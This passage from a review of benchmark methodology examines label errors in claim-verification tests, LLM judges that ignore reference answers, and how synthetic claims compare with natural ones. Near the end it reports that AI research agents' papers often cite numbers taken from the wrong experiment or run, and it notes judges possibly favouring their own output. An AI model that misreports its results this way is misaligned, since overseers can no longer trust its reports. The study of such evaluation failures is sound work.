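| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
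| Phi-4 | No | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

The human-written solution helped everywhere, but it helped most on questions the judge couldn't answer. The judge's own solution was a poor substitute. The quality of the solution mattered more than the quality of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the analysts more often when it had good solutions than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

Model-written solutions can be badly wrong. Krumdick and colleagues took some of their questions from MT-Bench, a popular chatbot test with solutions written by GPT-4, and found that 15 of the 40 solutions they used were incorrect or inconsistent. One problem was to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 used the right formula but dropped a minus sign, got an area of 0, and wrote that the points must lie on a straight line. The area is 3, so a judge that relied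 on this solution would mark every correct answer wrong.

*Do Before You Judge* found the same risk when a judge answers the question itself before marking other models' answers. Judges that answered correctly became much better at spotting mistakes, but judges that answered incorrectly marked the other models against their own wrong answers.

Fluent explanations don't reliably expose mistakes either. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge a model's answers to competition maths problems, sometimes with its working and sometimes without. They were right 84% of the time without the working and 81% with it. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, so it could easily be chance, but the working wasn't much help.

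Training can make a model's errors harder to spot. At one stage in the training of Tulu 3.1 8B, a small open model, judge models that could read its working caught 72% of the wrong arithmetic answers they had accepted without it. After Tulu was trained further on which responses people prefer, the judges caught only 60%. Across seven models, Zhu and colleagues found that the most accurate ones tended to produce the least detectable errors. If that carries over to test claims, a better generator will make fewer invalid claims, but a quick check will miss a larger share of them.

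### Judges that reject the answer they are given

A judge model given the gold answer doesn't always use it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to quiz questions with wrong ones and told thirteen judges to mark responses against the answer provided. For one question about goalkeepers, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or with Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football. A judge that follows the instruction should accept a response that names the replacement and reject one that names Buffon.

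Many judges did not do this. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every response. Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Plausible replacements lowered accuracy less, but GPT-4o still lost 22 points on the same questions.

The judges seem to have understood the task, because the drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge believed. More detailed instructions, worked examples and larger models didn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues therefore call it a fundamental limitation, but their results suggest that it is much smaller in models that reason before answering. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points on the science questions, while its reasoning version lost 14. GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points on any dataset.

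Some tests deliberately contradict the real world, such as the FEVER claims paired with invented evidence that Tim Roth is American. An older judge model might reject valid labels on such claims because the evidence conflicts with facts from its training. If researchers used that judge as a filter, they would discard the claims that show whether a verifier uses the evidence.

### Readers who can see the intended label

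Suppose 10% of the labels in a batch are wrong, and a reader properly checks 30% of the claims and accepts the rest because their labels look reasonable. The reader will catch about three wrong labels in every hundred claims and approve the other 97. A batch with a 97% approval rate can therefore still have 10% of its labels wrong.

This matters for *SynClaimEval* and ClaimDB. *SynClaimEval*'s annotators could see the labels they were checking, and they approved 97% to 99% of them. ClaimDB's panel of judges could also see the labels. A check can still be useful when the checker sees the label. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judge models on pairs of conversations, one of which contains a planted flaw. The researchers gave a checking model the source documents and told it which conversation had the flaw, where it was and what kind it was. The model still rejected 379 of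 1,200 pairs. But when the researchers read 120 of the pairs that had passed, they found that 17 (about 14%) were mislabelled or ambiguous.

There are two simple ways to find out how much a reader is merely agreeing with the labels. One is to put deliberately wrong labels on some of the claims and count how many the reader catches. The other is to hide the labels.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited VeriScore, a program that splits a model's answer into claims and compares each one with ten web search results. Two of the researchers judged the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, using only the evidence and not their own knowledge. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones.

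The gap probably exists because one good passage can show that a claim is supported, whereas an "unsupported" verdict is right only if none of the ten results supports the claim. VeriScore seems to have missed support that the annotators found. A judge model with the same weakness would approve an NEI label on a claim that the evidence entails, and this kind of mislabelling is common in generated NEI claims.

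The 65% figure could be 10 points too high or too low because, judging by the published agreement rates, it rests on only about 80 claims. It also leaves out the most debatable claims, those on which the two annotators disagreed (they agreed 78% of the time). The gap between "supported" and "unsupported" labels also depends on the evidence. When VeriScore's method used the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, the annotators confirmed 76% of "supported" labels and 78% of "unsupported" ones.

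The choice of evidence affected the labels even more. The Wikipedia passages supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web results had supported. Amatya and colleagues studied claims from real model answers, but the same would happen with synthetic claims. A not-enough-info label describes how a claim relates to a particular set of documents, so a reader needs the same documents to check it.

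### The traffic-law claim

Background knowledge causes the hardest disagreements. In one example from PARCEL, a New York decision upholds a ruling because a rational jury could have found a violation of "Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a)". The generated claim describes the case as an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". This describes the offence fairly, but the decision never uses those words. Demir and Canbaz label the claim NEI, while most of the models they tested labelled it supported.

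The argument for NEI is that a lawyer who cites a decision needs that decision to support the claim, and a statement can be good law without appearing in the case cited for it. A reader who has only the decision can't confirm the description. A model that fills gaps from memory will sometimes be wrong, since statute numbers are easy to confuse and legislatures amend statutes. FEVER's annotation rule about Shakira also required explicit evidence.

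But the decision cites the exact provision by number, and that number has a fixed public meaning. Anyone with the statute book can tell what the defendant did, and a lawyer reading the decision would probably look it up. PARCEL's definition of an entailed claim also favours this reading. A claim is entailed if the decision provides enough evidence to conclude that it is "semantically accurate", which doesn't require the same words. Demir and Canbaz write that the verifiers' minimal prompt leaves the models to use their "implicit legal reasoning", so a model that used its legal knowledge to read a citation was arguably doing what they asked.

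The missing words can't decide the matter by themselves. The source on the Veldmoor Bridge doesn't contain the phrase "the 1930s" either, and everyone accepts that 1932 entails it. What separates the two readings is whether the statute counts as part of the evidence. An instruction could settle that:

> The evidence is the decision and the text of any statute it cites, as that statute stood on the date of the decision. Use no other legal knowledge.

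Under this instruction the claim is entailed. To make it NEI, the instruction would have to read "Treat only the decision as evidence, and don't use anything you know about the contents of the statutes it cites." Either instruction works if the generator, the annotators and the verifiers all get the same one. The first is closer to how lawyers read, and it works best if the test supplies the statute, so that nobody has to remember it. The second requires a model to ignore information from its training, which many of the judge models tested by Lee and colleagues did badly.

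A careful test could present the claim both with and without the statute. The claim is entailed when the statute is attached and, under the stricter rule, NEI when it is not. Comparing the verifier's two answers would show whether it is using the documents or its memory.

### How often benchmark labels are in doubt

Cases like this are common enough to affect results. Seo and colleagues, whose audit of 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks found about 16% to be mislabelled or ambiguous, sorted the ambiguous ones by cause:

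| Cause of ambiguity | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37.7% | The document gives a surname and the claim gives a full name |
| Language | 29.6% | A key phrase has two meanings |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numbers | 10.1% | The document has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

One of the knowledge cases is a summary of a football story that only makes sense to a reader who knows that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. An annotator who doesn't follow football might not label the summary as supported, though a fan would. The traffic-law claim is in the same category because the reader must know what a statute number refers to.

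Reading all 1,749 examples carefully would have taken too long, at about four minutes each for every annotator, so Seo and colleagues used language models to find the doubtful ones:

1. Four large models labelled every example and explained their reasoning. In 40% of cases, at least one of them disagreed with the benchmark's label.
2. Three judge models examined the reasoning behind those disagreements. One looked at whether it covered the whole claim, another at whether it fitted the verdict and the third at whether each step was sound.
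3. If all three approved, the example went to two human annotators. This left 344 examples, about a fifth of the total.
4. The annotators decided whether the model's reasoning was right and whether the case was debatable.

At first the annotators agreed on only 52% of these examples. After a second round, they had classed 117 as mislabelled (6.7% of the full set) and 159 as ambiguous (9.1%). In the other 68, the models were wrong. The published counts before and after correction imply that more than half of the wrong labels marked a claim "unsupported" when the document did support it, an error also common in VeriScore's verdicts.

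The method misses any wrong label that all four models' answers matched, because nobody rechecked those labels. The annotators read a persuasive argument against the original label before deciding, which may have made them too ready to overturn it. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% to the original benchmarks. They had balanced the sample between labels and removed about 42% of the examples beforehand because a language model classified the claims as ambiguous or impossible to verify without context.

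The corrections changed the ranking of the models because several had similar scores. Before the corrections, *MiniCheck*'s verifier had a macro F1 of 73.4, and three larger models were within four points of it. Afterwards it scored 81.2 and the three larger models scored between 81.7 and 85.4, so it fell from second place to fifth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first both times.

Some of this shift may come from the method, because large general-purpose models flagged the doubtful labels, and the corrections they suggested would tend to favour similar models over a small specialised one. Seo and colleagues left the four flagging models out of the ranking to reduce this bias, but the models that overtook *MiniCheck*'s verifier are similar to those four.

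The same selection explains why OpenAI's o1 had a macro F1 of only 9.4 on the ambiguous examples, lower than the 13.5 of the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Those examples were included because strong models had disagreed with their labels, so another strong model was bound to do badly. A more informative result is that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85% of the clear examples but only 69% of the ambiguous ones.

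### Claims about things that don't exist

A test can exclude background knowledge by using claims about things nobody can know. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses a collection with more than 6,000 such claims, made for an earlier study. Examples are "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" and "Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers".

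A small program called a Markov chain generated the names. It counts how often each letter follows each short run of letters in a list of real names, such as city names. Then it builds a new name one letter at a time, choosing each letter according to those counts. The result looks like a city name, but no real city has it.

Dies and colleagues use the claims to study what models believe, as examples of statements that a model should treat as neither true nor false. The claims have no source to check them against, and adding one would make them more useful for testing a verifier. If a short article places the city of Norminsk in Jamoates, the claim that Norminsk is in Jamoates is entailed. If the article places it in another invented country, the claim is contradicted, and if the article covers only the city's climate, the claim is NEI. Because the places are invented, an expert on geography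 has no advantage in checking the label, and a model can't have memorised the answer. The same is true of the Veldmoor Bridge.

In experiments by Lee and colleagues, judges were more likely to ignore a replacement answer when it was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. Invented names should also reduce this problem, because a judge has no prior information about Norminsk to rely on instead.

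If only the NEI claims contain invented names, a verifier can learn to answer NEI whenever a claim contains a strange word, so claims with all three labels need invented names. "Norminsk" sounds Russian, which might make a claim that the city is in Brazil look false. The program can also produce a name that already exists, such as Alumil, which is a Greek aluminium company, though not a medicine. The instruction must tell readers to judge the claim against the source. Otherwise, someone could reasonably argue that a claim about a non-existent city is false.

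A test that uses invented entities to exclude real-world knowledge also can't show how a verifier handles that knowledge. The traffic-law claim, for example, is hard because it depends on knowledge that a lawyer would be expected to have.

### What wrong labels do to a score

A perfect verifier loses a point for every wrong label. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, its measured accuracy is 1 − *e*. For a verifier with true accuracy *a*, the measured accuracy on a three-label test is about

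*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*/2

The first term covers correct verdicts on correctly labelled claims. The second covers the lucky cases in which the verifier makes a mistake and the label is wrong in the same way, assuming that this happens half the time. The formula gives these scores:

| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
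| 95% | 90.4% | 85.8% | 76.5% |
| 90% | 85.8% | 81.5% | 73.0% |

Wrong labels lower every score and shrink the gaps between verifiers. With 20% of labels wrong, a real difference of 10 points is measured as 7.

Label errors distort some measures more than others. Suppose a test has 1,000 claims per label and its only errors are 150 claims labeled NEI that the evidence actually entails. Then 5% of all labels are wrong, and a perfect verifier has a measured accuracy of 95%. It also calls 150 of the 2,000 claims labeled contradicted or NEI entailed, so its measured false entailment rate is 7.5%. Several of the verifiers tested on PARCEL and ClaimDB have rates around that level or lower, so even a small number of wrong NEI labels can account for much of a verifier's measured rate.

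A verifier that shares the generator's mistakes can also score higher than a perfect one. Something similar may have happened in *RankJudge*, where GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations and then came second of 21 judges. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 dropped to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. They attribute this to models favouring their own output. Shared mistakes about the labels could have the same effect, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the rankings alone.

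#### Why the hardest items are the least reliable

As verifiers become more accurate, mislabelled claims make up a larger share of the "hard" claims they still appear to get wrong. If 50 of 1,000 claims are mislabelled, a verifier that is right 95% of the time will disagree with about 48 of the wrong labels because it is right, and with about 48 of the correct labels because it is wrong. About half of its apparent mistakes are therefore labelling errors. For a verifier that is right 99% of the time, the share rises to about 84%.

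Tang and colleagues found this pattern in their own data. They rated judges and items together using the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. If a judge has strength *θⱼ* and an item has difficulty *θ_q*, the chance that the judge gets the item right is

*P*(correct) = *θⱼ* / (*θⱼ* + *θ_q*)

A pair that strong judges keep getting "wrong" receives a high difficulty rating, whether it is hard or mislabelled. In one sample of 120 pairs, most of the 17 problem pairs were near the top of the difficulty scale, so the hardest 5% of pairs were removed from the published test.

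They also fine-tuned a small model on pairs of different difficulty. Training on the easiest 60% gave more than twice the score of training on the hardest 20%. This could be because the hard pairs have worse labels, but a small model might also learn less from hard examples that are labelled correctly.

Cutting the hardest items also discards correctly labelled ones, which are the best at separating strong verifiers. The ranking here was almost identical with the hardest 5% put back. People could instead relabel those items without seeing the intended labels, which takes more work but concentrates it where errors are most likely.

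#### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Most evaluations treat a judge model's verdicts as the truth or apply only rough fixes, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. The basic idea takes only a line of algebra. If a judge approves a share *t* of valid labels and a share *f* of invalid ones, and approves a share *q* of all labels, then the share that is really valid is

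(*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Suppose a judge approves 98% of valid labels and 40% of invalid ones, and approves 92% of a new batch. The formula gives 0.52 / 0.58, or about 90% valid. So about 10% of the labels were wrong, although the judge rejected only 8%. Among the claims that pass, about 4.5% still have the wrong label. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the two approval rates, which must be measured on a sample labelled by people. A judge may also do much worse on one kind of claim than another.

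The correction can be large. VeriScore labels about 43% of the claims in biographies by Llama 3.1 8B as supported. If the audit rates applied to all these claims, the true figure would be 0.97 × 43% plus 0.35 × 57%, or about 62%. This estimate is rough because the audit rates exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed.

### One label or several?

When careful readers disagree about a claim, giving it a single label hides their disagreement. The four people who checked SNLI's claim about the happy woman in a fairy costume chose all three labels between them. A test could instead label each claim with the distribution of votes, such as 60% entailed and 40% NEI. A verifier that answered "entailed" would then get partial credit, or the test could accept any label that enough readers chose. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) applies this idea to judge models, training them to match the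 distribution of human judgements instead of a single verdict.

Graded labels would have clear advantages for the ambiguous examples that Seo and colleagues found. Deleting those examples makes a benchmark cleaner but less like real text, where such claims are common. Keeping them with a single label counts reasonable answers as errors. With a distribution over labels, a developer could also see whether a verifier is uncertain about the same claims as people are.

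Collecting many human judgements per item is expensive, and *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* notes that most existing datasets have only one. Even ten give a rough estimate. If readers in general would split 60 to 40, a sample of ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points takes nearly a hundred readers. A language model could supply a hundred verdicts cheaply, but they would measure how much that model varies, not how much people do.

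A split vote can have several causes. If half the readers of the traffic-law claim are lawyers and half aren't, they might divide evenly between entailed and NEI. The label "50% entailed" would then depend on the mix of readers, and adding lawyers would change it even though the decision and the claim stayed the same. The label also depends on the readers when a vote splits because some of them missed a sentence. In *FEVEROUS*, most of the disagreement disappeared when annotators had selected the same evidence.

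It therefore makes sense to settle the instructions and the evidence first, and to keep several labels only for the claims that still divide readers. For the traffic-law claim, two labels, one with the statute and one without, would be more useful than their average. An extra document would not help with the woman in the fairy costume, because whether a smile means she is happy, or whether "costumed" suggests a fairy outfit, depends on how people use words. In that case, a distribution of votes is probably the most accurate label available.

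## How far scores on synthetic claims carry over to real ones

Even if every label in a generated test is correct, the score may be a poor guide to how a verifier handles claims that weren't written for testing, because the generated claims may contain different kinds of mistakes or many more of them. In *Mycelium*, a review of tests for detecting unsupported model output, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort test sets by where the errors come from. Natural errors occur in ordinary model output and are found afterwards by annotators. Researchers insert synthetic errors directly, and they can also provoke errors, for example by withholding the text a model needs to answer a question. Belikova and Rykov warn that good results on planted errors don't necessarily transfer to natural ones.

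Few studies have run the same verifiers on both kinds, and their results are mixed.

### Fake citations, planted and real

One of the most detailed comparisons is about citations. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, asked language models to spot references that were invented or had wrong details. A reference is a simple kind of claim, that a paper with this title and these authors appeared at this venue. In the main test the models had no evidence to read, so they had to rely on memory. These are the shares that three of them flagged:

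| Reference | Number | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, edited by a program | 410 | 87% | 94% | 85% |
| Fake, written by a language model | 90 | 73% | 72% | 66% |
| Fake, found in published papers | 46 | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| Genuine | 513 | 53% | 70% | 41% |

The ranking of the three models carried over fairly well from synthetic fakes to real ones. GPT-5.1 caught the smallest share of fakes in every group, partly because it flagged fewer references of any kind. Qwen and DeepSeek swapped ranks between the edited fakes and the real fakes, but they were only two references apart on the real fakes. The catch rates did not carry over, since all three models caught a far larger share of the real fakes than of the model-written ones.

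Real-world fakes may be easier to catch because they usually have several faults. Of the real-world fakes with published details, 79% had more than one faulty field, compared with 13% of the program-edited ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 95% of fakes with several faults and 88% of those with one. The real-world fakes also came from audits, which may have missed the subtle ones.

The model-written group also had labelling errors: a later check found that 23 of the 113 supposedly invented references it originally contained were real papers.

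*HalluPeer* (2026) offers some evidence that training on planted errors helps with detecting real ones. Its detectors were trained on errors a model had inserted into peer reviews, then tested on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 errors. The best-documented detector, based on Qwen3-32B, caught all 20. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 83%.

An older result from machine translation is less encouraging. *HalOmi* (2023) compared detection methods on natural translation errors and on errors from a deliberately disturbed model. It concluded that findings about the methods would probably not transfer between the two kinds of error.

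### Numbers from the wrong experiment

A study from October 2026 shows how a synthetic test can favour the wrong verifier. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined research papers written by AI agents, whose result files are public. They built a checker that accepts a number in a paper only if it can trace the number to the right result. The checker doesn't use a language model:

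1. It searches the agent's result files for the same value, allowing for rounding.
2. It scores how many words the sentence or table cell around the number shares with the label and location of the matching result.
3. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are the same claim with a slightly different number. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
4. It accepts the number if the word score is high enough and beats the score of every decoy.

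To estimate how often the checker accepts false claims, Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried one more decoy per claim, which the third step had not used. They also had people label real numbers from 18 papers. Leaving out settings and extraction errors, 158 numbers were traceable to the right result and 53 were not. Here are the results for the complete checker and for simpler versions of it:

| Rule | Decoys accepted | Untraceable real numbers accepted | Traceable real numbers accepted |
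|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 87.4% | 50 of 53 | 158 of 158 |
| Word score only | 18.9% | 8 of 53 | 95 of 158 |
| Decoy comparison only | 3.8% | 16 of 53 | 104 of 158 |
| Both | 1.3% | 7 of 53 | 78 of 158 |

In tests on decoys, the decoy comparison looks five times safer than the word score. On real numbers it made twice as many mistakes, 16 against 8, with seven mistakes common to both rules. A developer who chose between the rules by testing them on decoys would have picked the worse one for these papers.

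The decoy comparison protects against invented numbers, which were rare here. Of the 53 untraceable numbers, 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. One paper gave a multiplier of 1.57 that matched only a timing of 1.57 seconds. A number taken from a similar experiment can beat its decoys because its label in the files may share many words with the claim. The decoys' values are usually in the files too, but mostly under labels that have little in common with the claim.

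The gap between the checker's acceptance rates for decoys (1.3%) and for real untraceable numbers (7 of 53, or 13%) is exaggerated, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately labelled extra numbers that the checker had accepted. Their weighted figures for the held-out papers imply that it accepts about 3% of untraceable numbers, but that estimate depends on only two mistakes.

The language model Claude Opus 5.5 was given the same guide and candidate results as the annotators. It made the opposite trade-off, accepting 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 untraceable ones.

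### What natural test sets measure

Natural claims are not automatically a demanding test. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, studied LLM-AggreFact, the collection of datasets assembled for *MiniCheck*. They had GPT-4o-mini label 30,400 claims and explain its reasoning, and kept the 24,100 explanations that led to the correct label. After reading 1,000 of these, they identified six kinds of reasoning:

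- matching the claim directly to a passage
- working out what the document implies
- noticing that the document lacks the information
- combining several passages
- noticing that the claim is broader or narrower than the evidence
- checking a procedure step by step

Direct matching was by far the most common type. Rao and Callison-Burch counted 27,988 instances but gave no percentage. The count can't be converted into a share of the claims because it exceeds the number of explanations. Reasoning with numbers was nearly absent, as was step-by-step checking, which accounted for at most about 0.9% in any of the nine datasets. Combining passages was rare overall but occurred in about half the cases in one set of news summaries.

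In one example of the gap, *MiniCheck*'s 7-billion-parameter verifier rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C when the document gave the boiling point as 212°F, apparently because the number was different.

The analysis probably overstates how easy the collection is. It discarded the 21% of cases where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, which would have removed many hard claims, and a model's explanation may not reveal everything needed to verify a claim. Still, the result complicates validating a synthetic test by showing that verifiers rank the same on it as on natural claims. If both tests mostly reward matching, the rankings could agree without showing much about how verifiers handle harder claims.

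Verifiers also make different errors in different fields. For a small verifier that Rao and Callison-Burch trained, shared wording caused the most errors on general claims. On scientific claims, 41% of its errors came from requiring too much evidence, and on mathematical claims, 43% came from faulty arithmetic.

### Similar benchmark scores, different answers

Two verifiers with similar scores on the same natural benchmark can still disagree widely about new claims. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that summarises Reddit discussions. They split its answers into single claims and had two verifiers check 2,000 of them against the source comments. *MiniCheck*'s verifier labelled 28.8% of the claims unsupported, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 11.0% unsupported.

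On LLM-AggreFact, by contrast, the first verifier has a balanced accuracy of 77.4%, and GPT-4o-mini matched about 79% of the labels in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch. The measures and prompts differ, but one could not predict from these scores that one verifier would flag more than twice as many claims as the other.

At least one of the two verifiers flagged 31.1% of the Reddit claims, and both flagged the same 8.7%. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.42 when the evidence was the comments quoted in the answer, and 0.09 when it was comments that Reddit Answers had retrieved but not shown. Goyal and colleagues had no human labels to determine which verifier was more accurate, so they treat neither rate as precise.

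The benchmark score can't settle it either. Let *s* be the share of unsupported claims that a verifier flags and *f* the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. A balanced accuracy of 77.4% means that *s* − *f* = 0.548. If *π* is the true share of unsupported claims, the verifier flags *f* + 0.548*π* of all claims, so

*π* = (0.288 − *f*) / 0.548

If *f* is 0, 53% of the Reddit claims are unsupported, and if *f* is 28.8%, none are. Even if the benchmark score carried over exactly, the unsupported share could be anywhere from 0 to 53%.

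Comparisons between topics were more consistent across the two verifiers. Both found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance, 37.5% for one and 13.5% for the other.

### The effect of label balance

Generated tests often have equal numbers of each label, but in many real settings most claims are supported. Suppose a verifier flags 90% of unsupported claims (*s* = 0.9) and 5% of supported ones (*f* = 0.05). The share of its flags that are correct is

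*sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

| Share of claims that are unsupported | Correct flags | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 92.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 82% | 94.0% | 80% |
| 5% | 49% | 94.8% | 95% |
| 2% | 27% | 94.9% | 98% |

If one claim in twenty is unsupported, a batch of 1,000 contains 50 unsupported claims. The verifier flags 45 of them, along with about 48 of the 950 supported claims. More than half of its flags are therefore false alarms, even though its accuracy is higher than on the balanced test.

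The peer-review detector in *HalluPeer* caught every genuine error but also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews. If each error was in a different review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms and 20 correct flags, so only about 7% of its flags were right.

Label balance can also change which verifier scores best. In the citation test by Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the fakes but flagged 70% of the genuine references, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% and flagged 5%. About 54% of the references were fake, and DeepSeek had the higher F1 for detecting them, 0.73 against 0.63. If only 2% were fake, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for papers submitted to a conference, the same rates would give F1 scores of about 0.05 for DeepSeek and 0.24 for Gemini.

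A verifier tuned on one mix of labels may also fail on another. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, a small inference model had a macro F1 of 0.72 on the 166 claims used to choose its decision rule, none of which were NEI. On the full benchmark, where half the claims are NEI, its macro F1 fell to 0.32. The rule compares support only with contradiction and answers NEI only when the two are almost equal, so it can rarely give the benchmark's most common label.

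Adding claims from another source to a test can make the labels easier to guess. In that benchmark, all the contradicted claims come from one dataset and all the not-enough-info (NEI) claims from another. A program that recognised only which dataset a claim came from could get 65% right, compared with 50% for always answering NEI.

The mix of unsupported claims also affects scores. PARCEL has twice as many refuted claims as NEI ones, whereas Niwa and colleagues found more than twice as many NEI claims as refuted ones in real model answers. With the mix found in real answers, the average false entailment rate on PARCEL would be about 12% instead of 8%. Readers can make this correction themselves if results are published separately for each label. But it assumes that the verifier does as well on natural claims as on synthetic ones with the same label, and reweighting can't correct for synthetic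 claims that contain the wrong kind of error.

### When the generator and verifier are related

Researchers sometimes test a model on claims it wrote. This could lower its score, because it may miss errors that it treated as plausible when writing them. It could also raise the score, as may have happened when GPT-5.5 judged its own conversations in Tang and colleagues' study.

The citation test helps show whether a model is worse at detecting fakes it wrote itself, because GPT-5.1 wrote most of the model-written ones. GPT-5.1's detection rate was 19 percentage points lower on these than on the program-edited fakes. The drop was 14 points for Qwen and 21 for DeepSeek, which had not written them. Since GPT-5.1's drop is close to the average of the other two, the model-written fakes were probably just harder to detect. With only 90 of them, the test could still miss a moderate effect in either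 direction.

*Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) reports an average F1 of only 0.613 for prompted models looking for errors they had generated. The average doesn't cover models judging another model's errors, so we can't tell from it whether models find their own errors easier or harder to detect. Detectors fine-tuned on the generated data averaged 0.938, which suggests that the errors had patterns a detector could learn.

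Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the agents' papers that GPT-6 Astra had already graded. Claude marked fewer integrity criteria as failed overall. The failure rate dropped by 8.6 points for papers by Anthropic's agents, 3.8 for open models and 2.2 for OpenAI's agents. This could be favouritism, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. OpenAI's agents had also failed only 3.5% of the criteria under GPT-6 Astra's grading, so their rate could not fall much further.

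Detector scores may depend less on the writing style of the model that inserts the errors than on the instructions it follows. *HalluPeer* trained detectors on errors inserted by Qwen and tested them on errors inserted by two other models. On the first of its three tasks, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02. All the models used the same list of error types and the same procedure, so the result doesn't show how the detectors would do on errors made with a different list or procedure.

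### The case for synthetic claims

The best argument for synthetic claims is that they test whether a verifier can handle difficult cases, even if real claims seldom resemble them. Software developers likewise test programs on awkward inputs that users rarely enter. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) defends synthetic errors on similar grounds. Real errors are scarce during development, and developers can write test cases for the subtle inconsistencies that worry them most.

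At the error rate found in the real peer reviews, collecting 500 real errors would mean reading about 29,000 reviews. A generator can produce 500 errors of each type, so testers can find specific weaknesses. In the citation test, GPT-5.1 detected every reference with a non-existent venue but only 45% of those with another paper's authors. Real-world fake references would have been less informative, because most have several faults and a correct verdict doesn't show which one the model detected.

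Another advantage of synthetic claims is that a generator can produce them from last week's documents, whereas natural claims need new annotation each time. Newer claims are useful because a verifier may have seen an old public test during training and may struggle with anything more recent. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine references in the main citation test but 76% of those in a set of more recent papers.

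Natural test sets are also selective. *OptArgus* (2026), which checks mathematical models that AI systems write for planning problems, uses both planted errors and natural ones labelled by experts. Its natural set leaves out some of the strongest commercial AI systems because they made too few mistakes. The errors of weaker systems may differ from those that stronger ones still make. Human labels can be wrong too, and Seo and colleagues found that correcting them changed the ranking of verifiers.

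These arguments justify using synthetic claims to measure how a verifier handles a known type of error. They don't show which types to test, which is where the numerical decoys fell short. Even a small sample of natural claims can help with that choice. The 53 untraceable numbers showed that agents mostly report real results in the wrong place. A generator could produce thousands of similar errors by taking a number from one experiment and attributing it to another.
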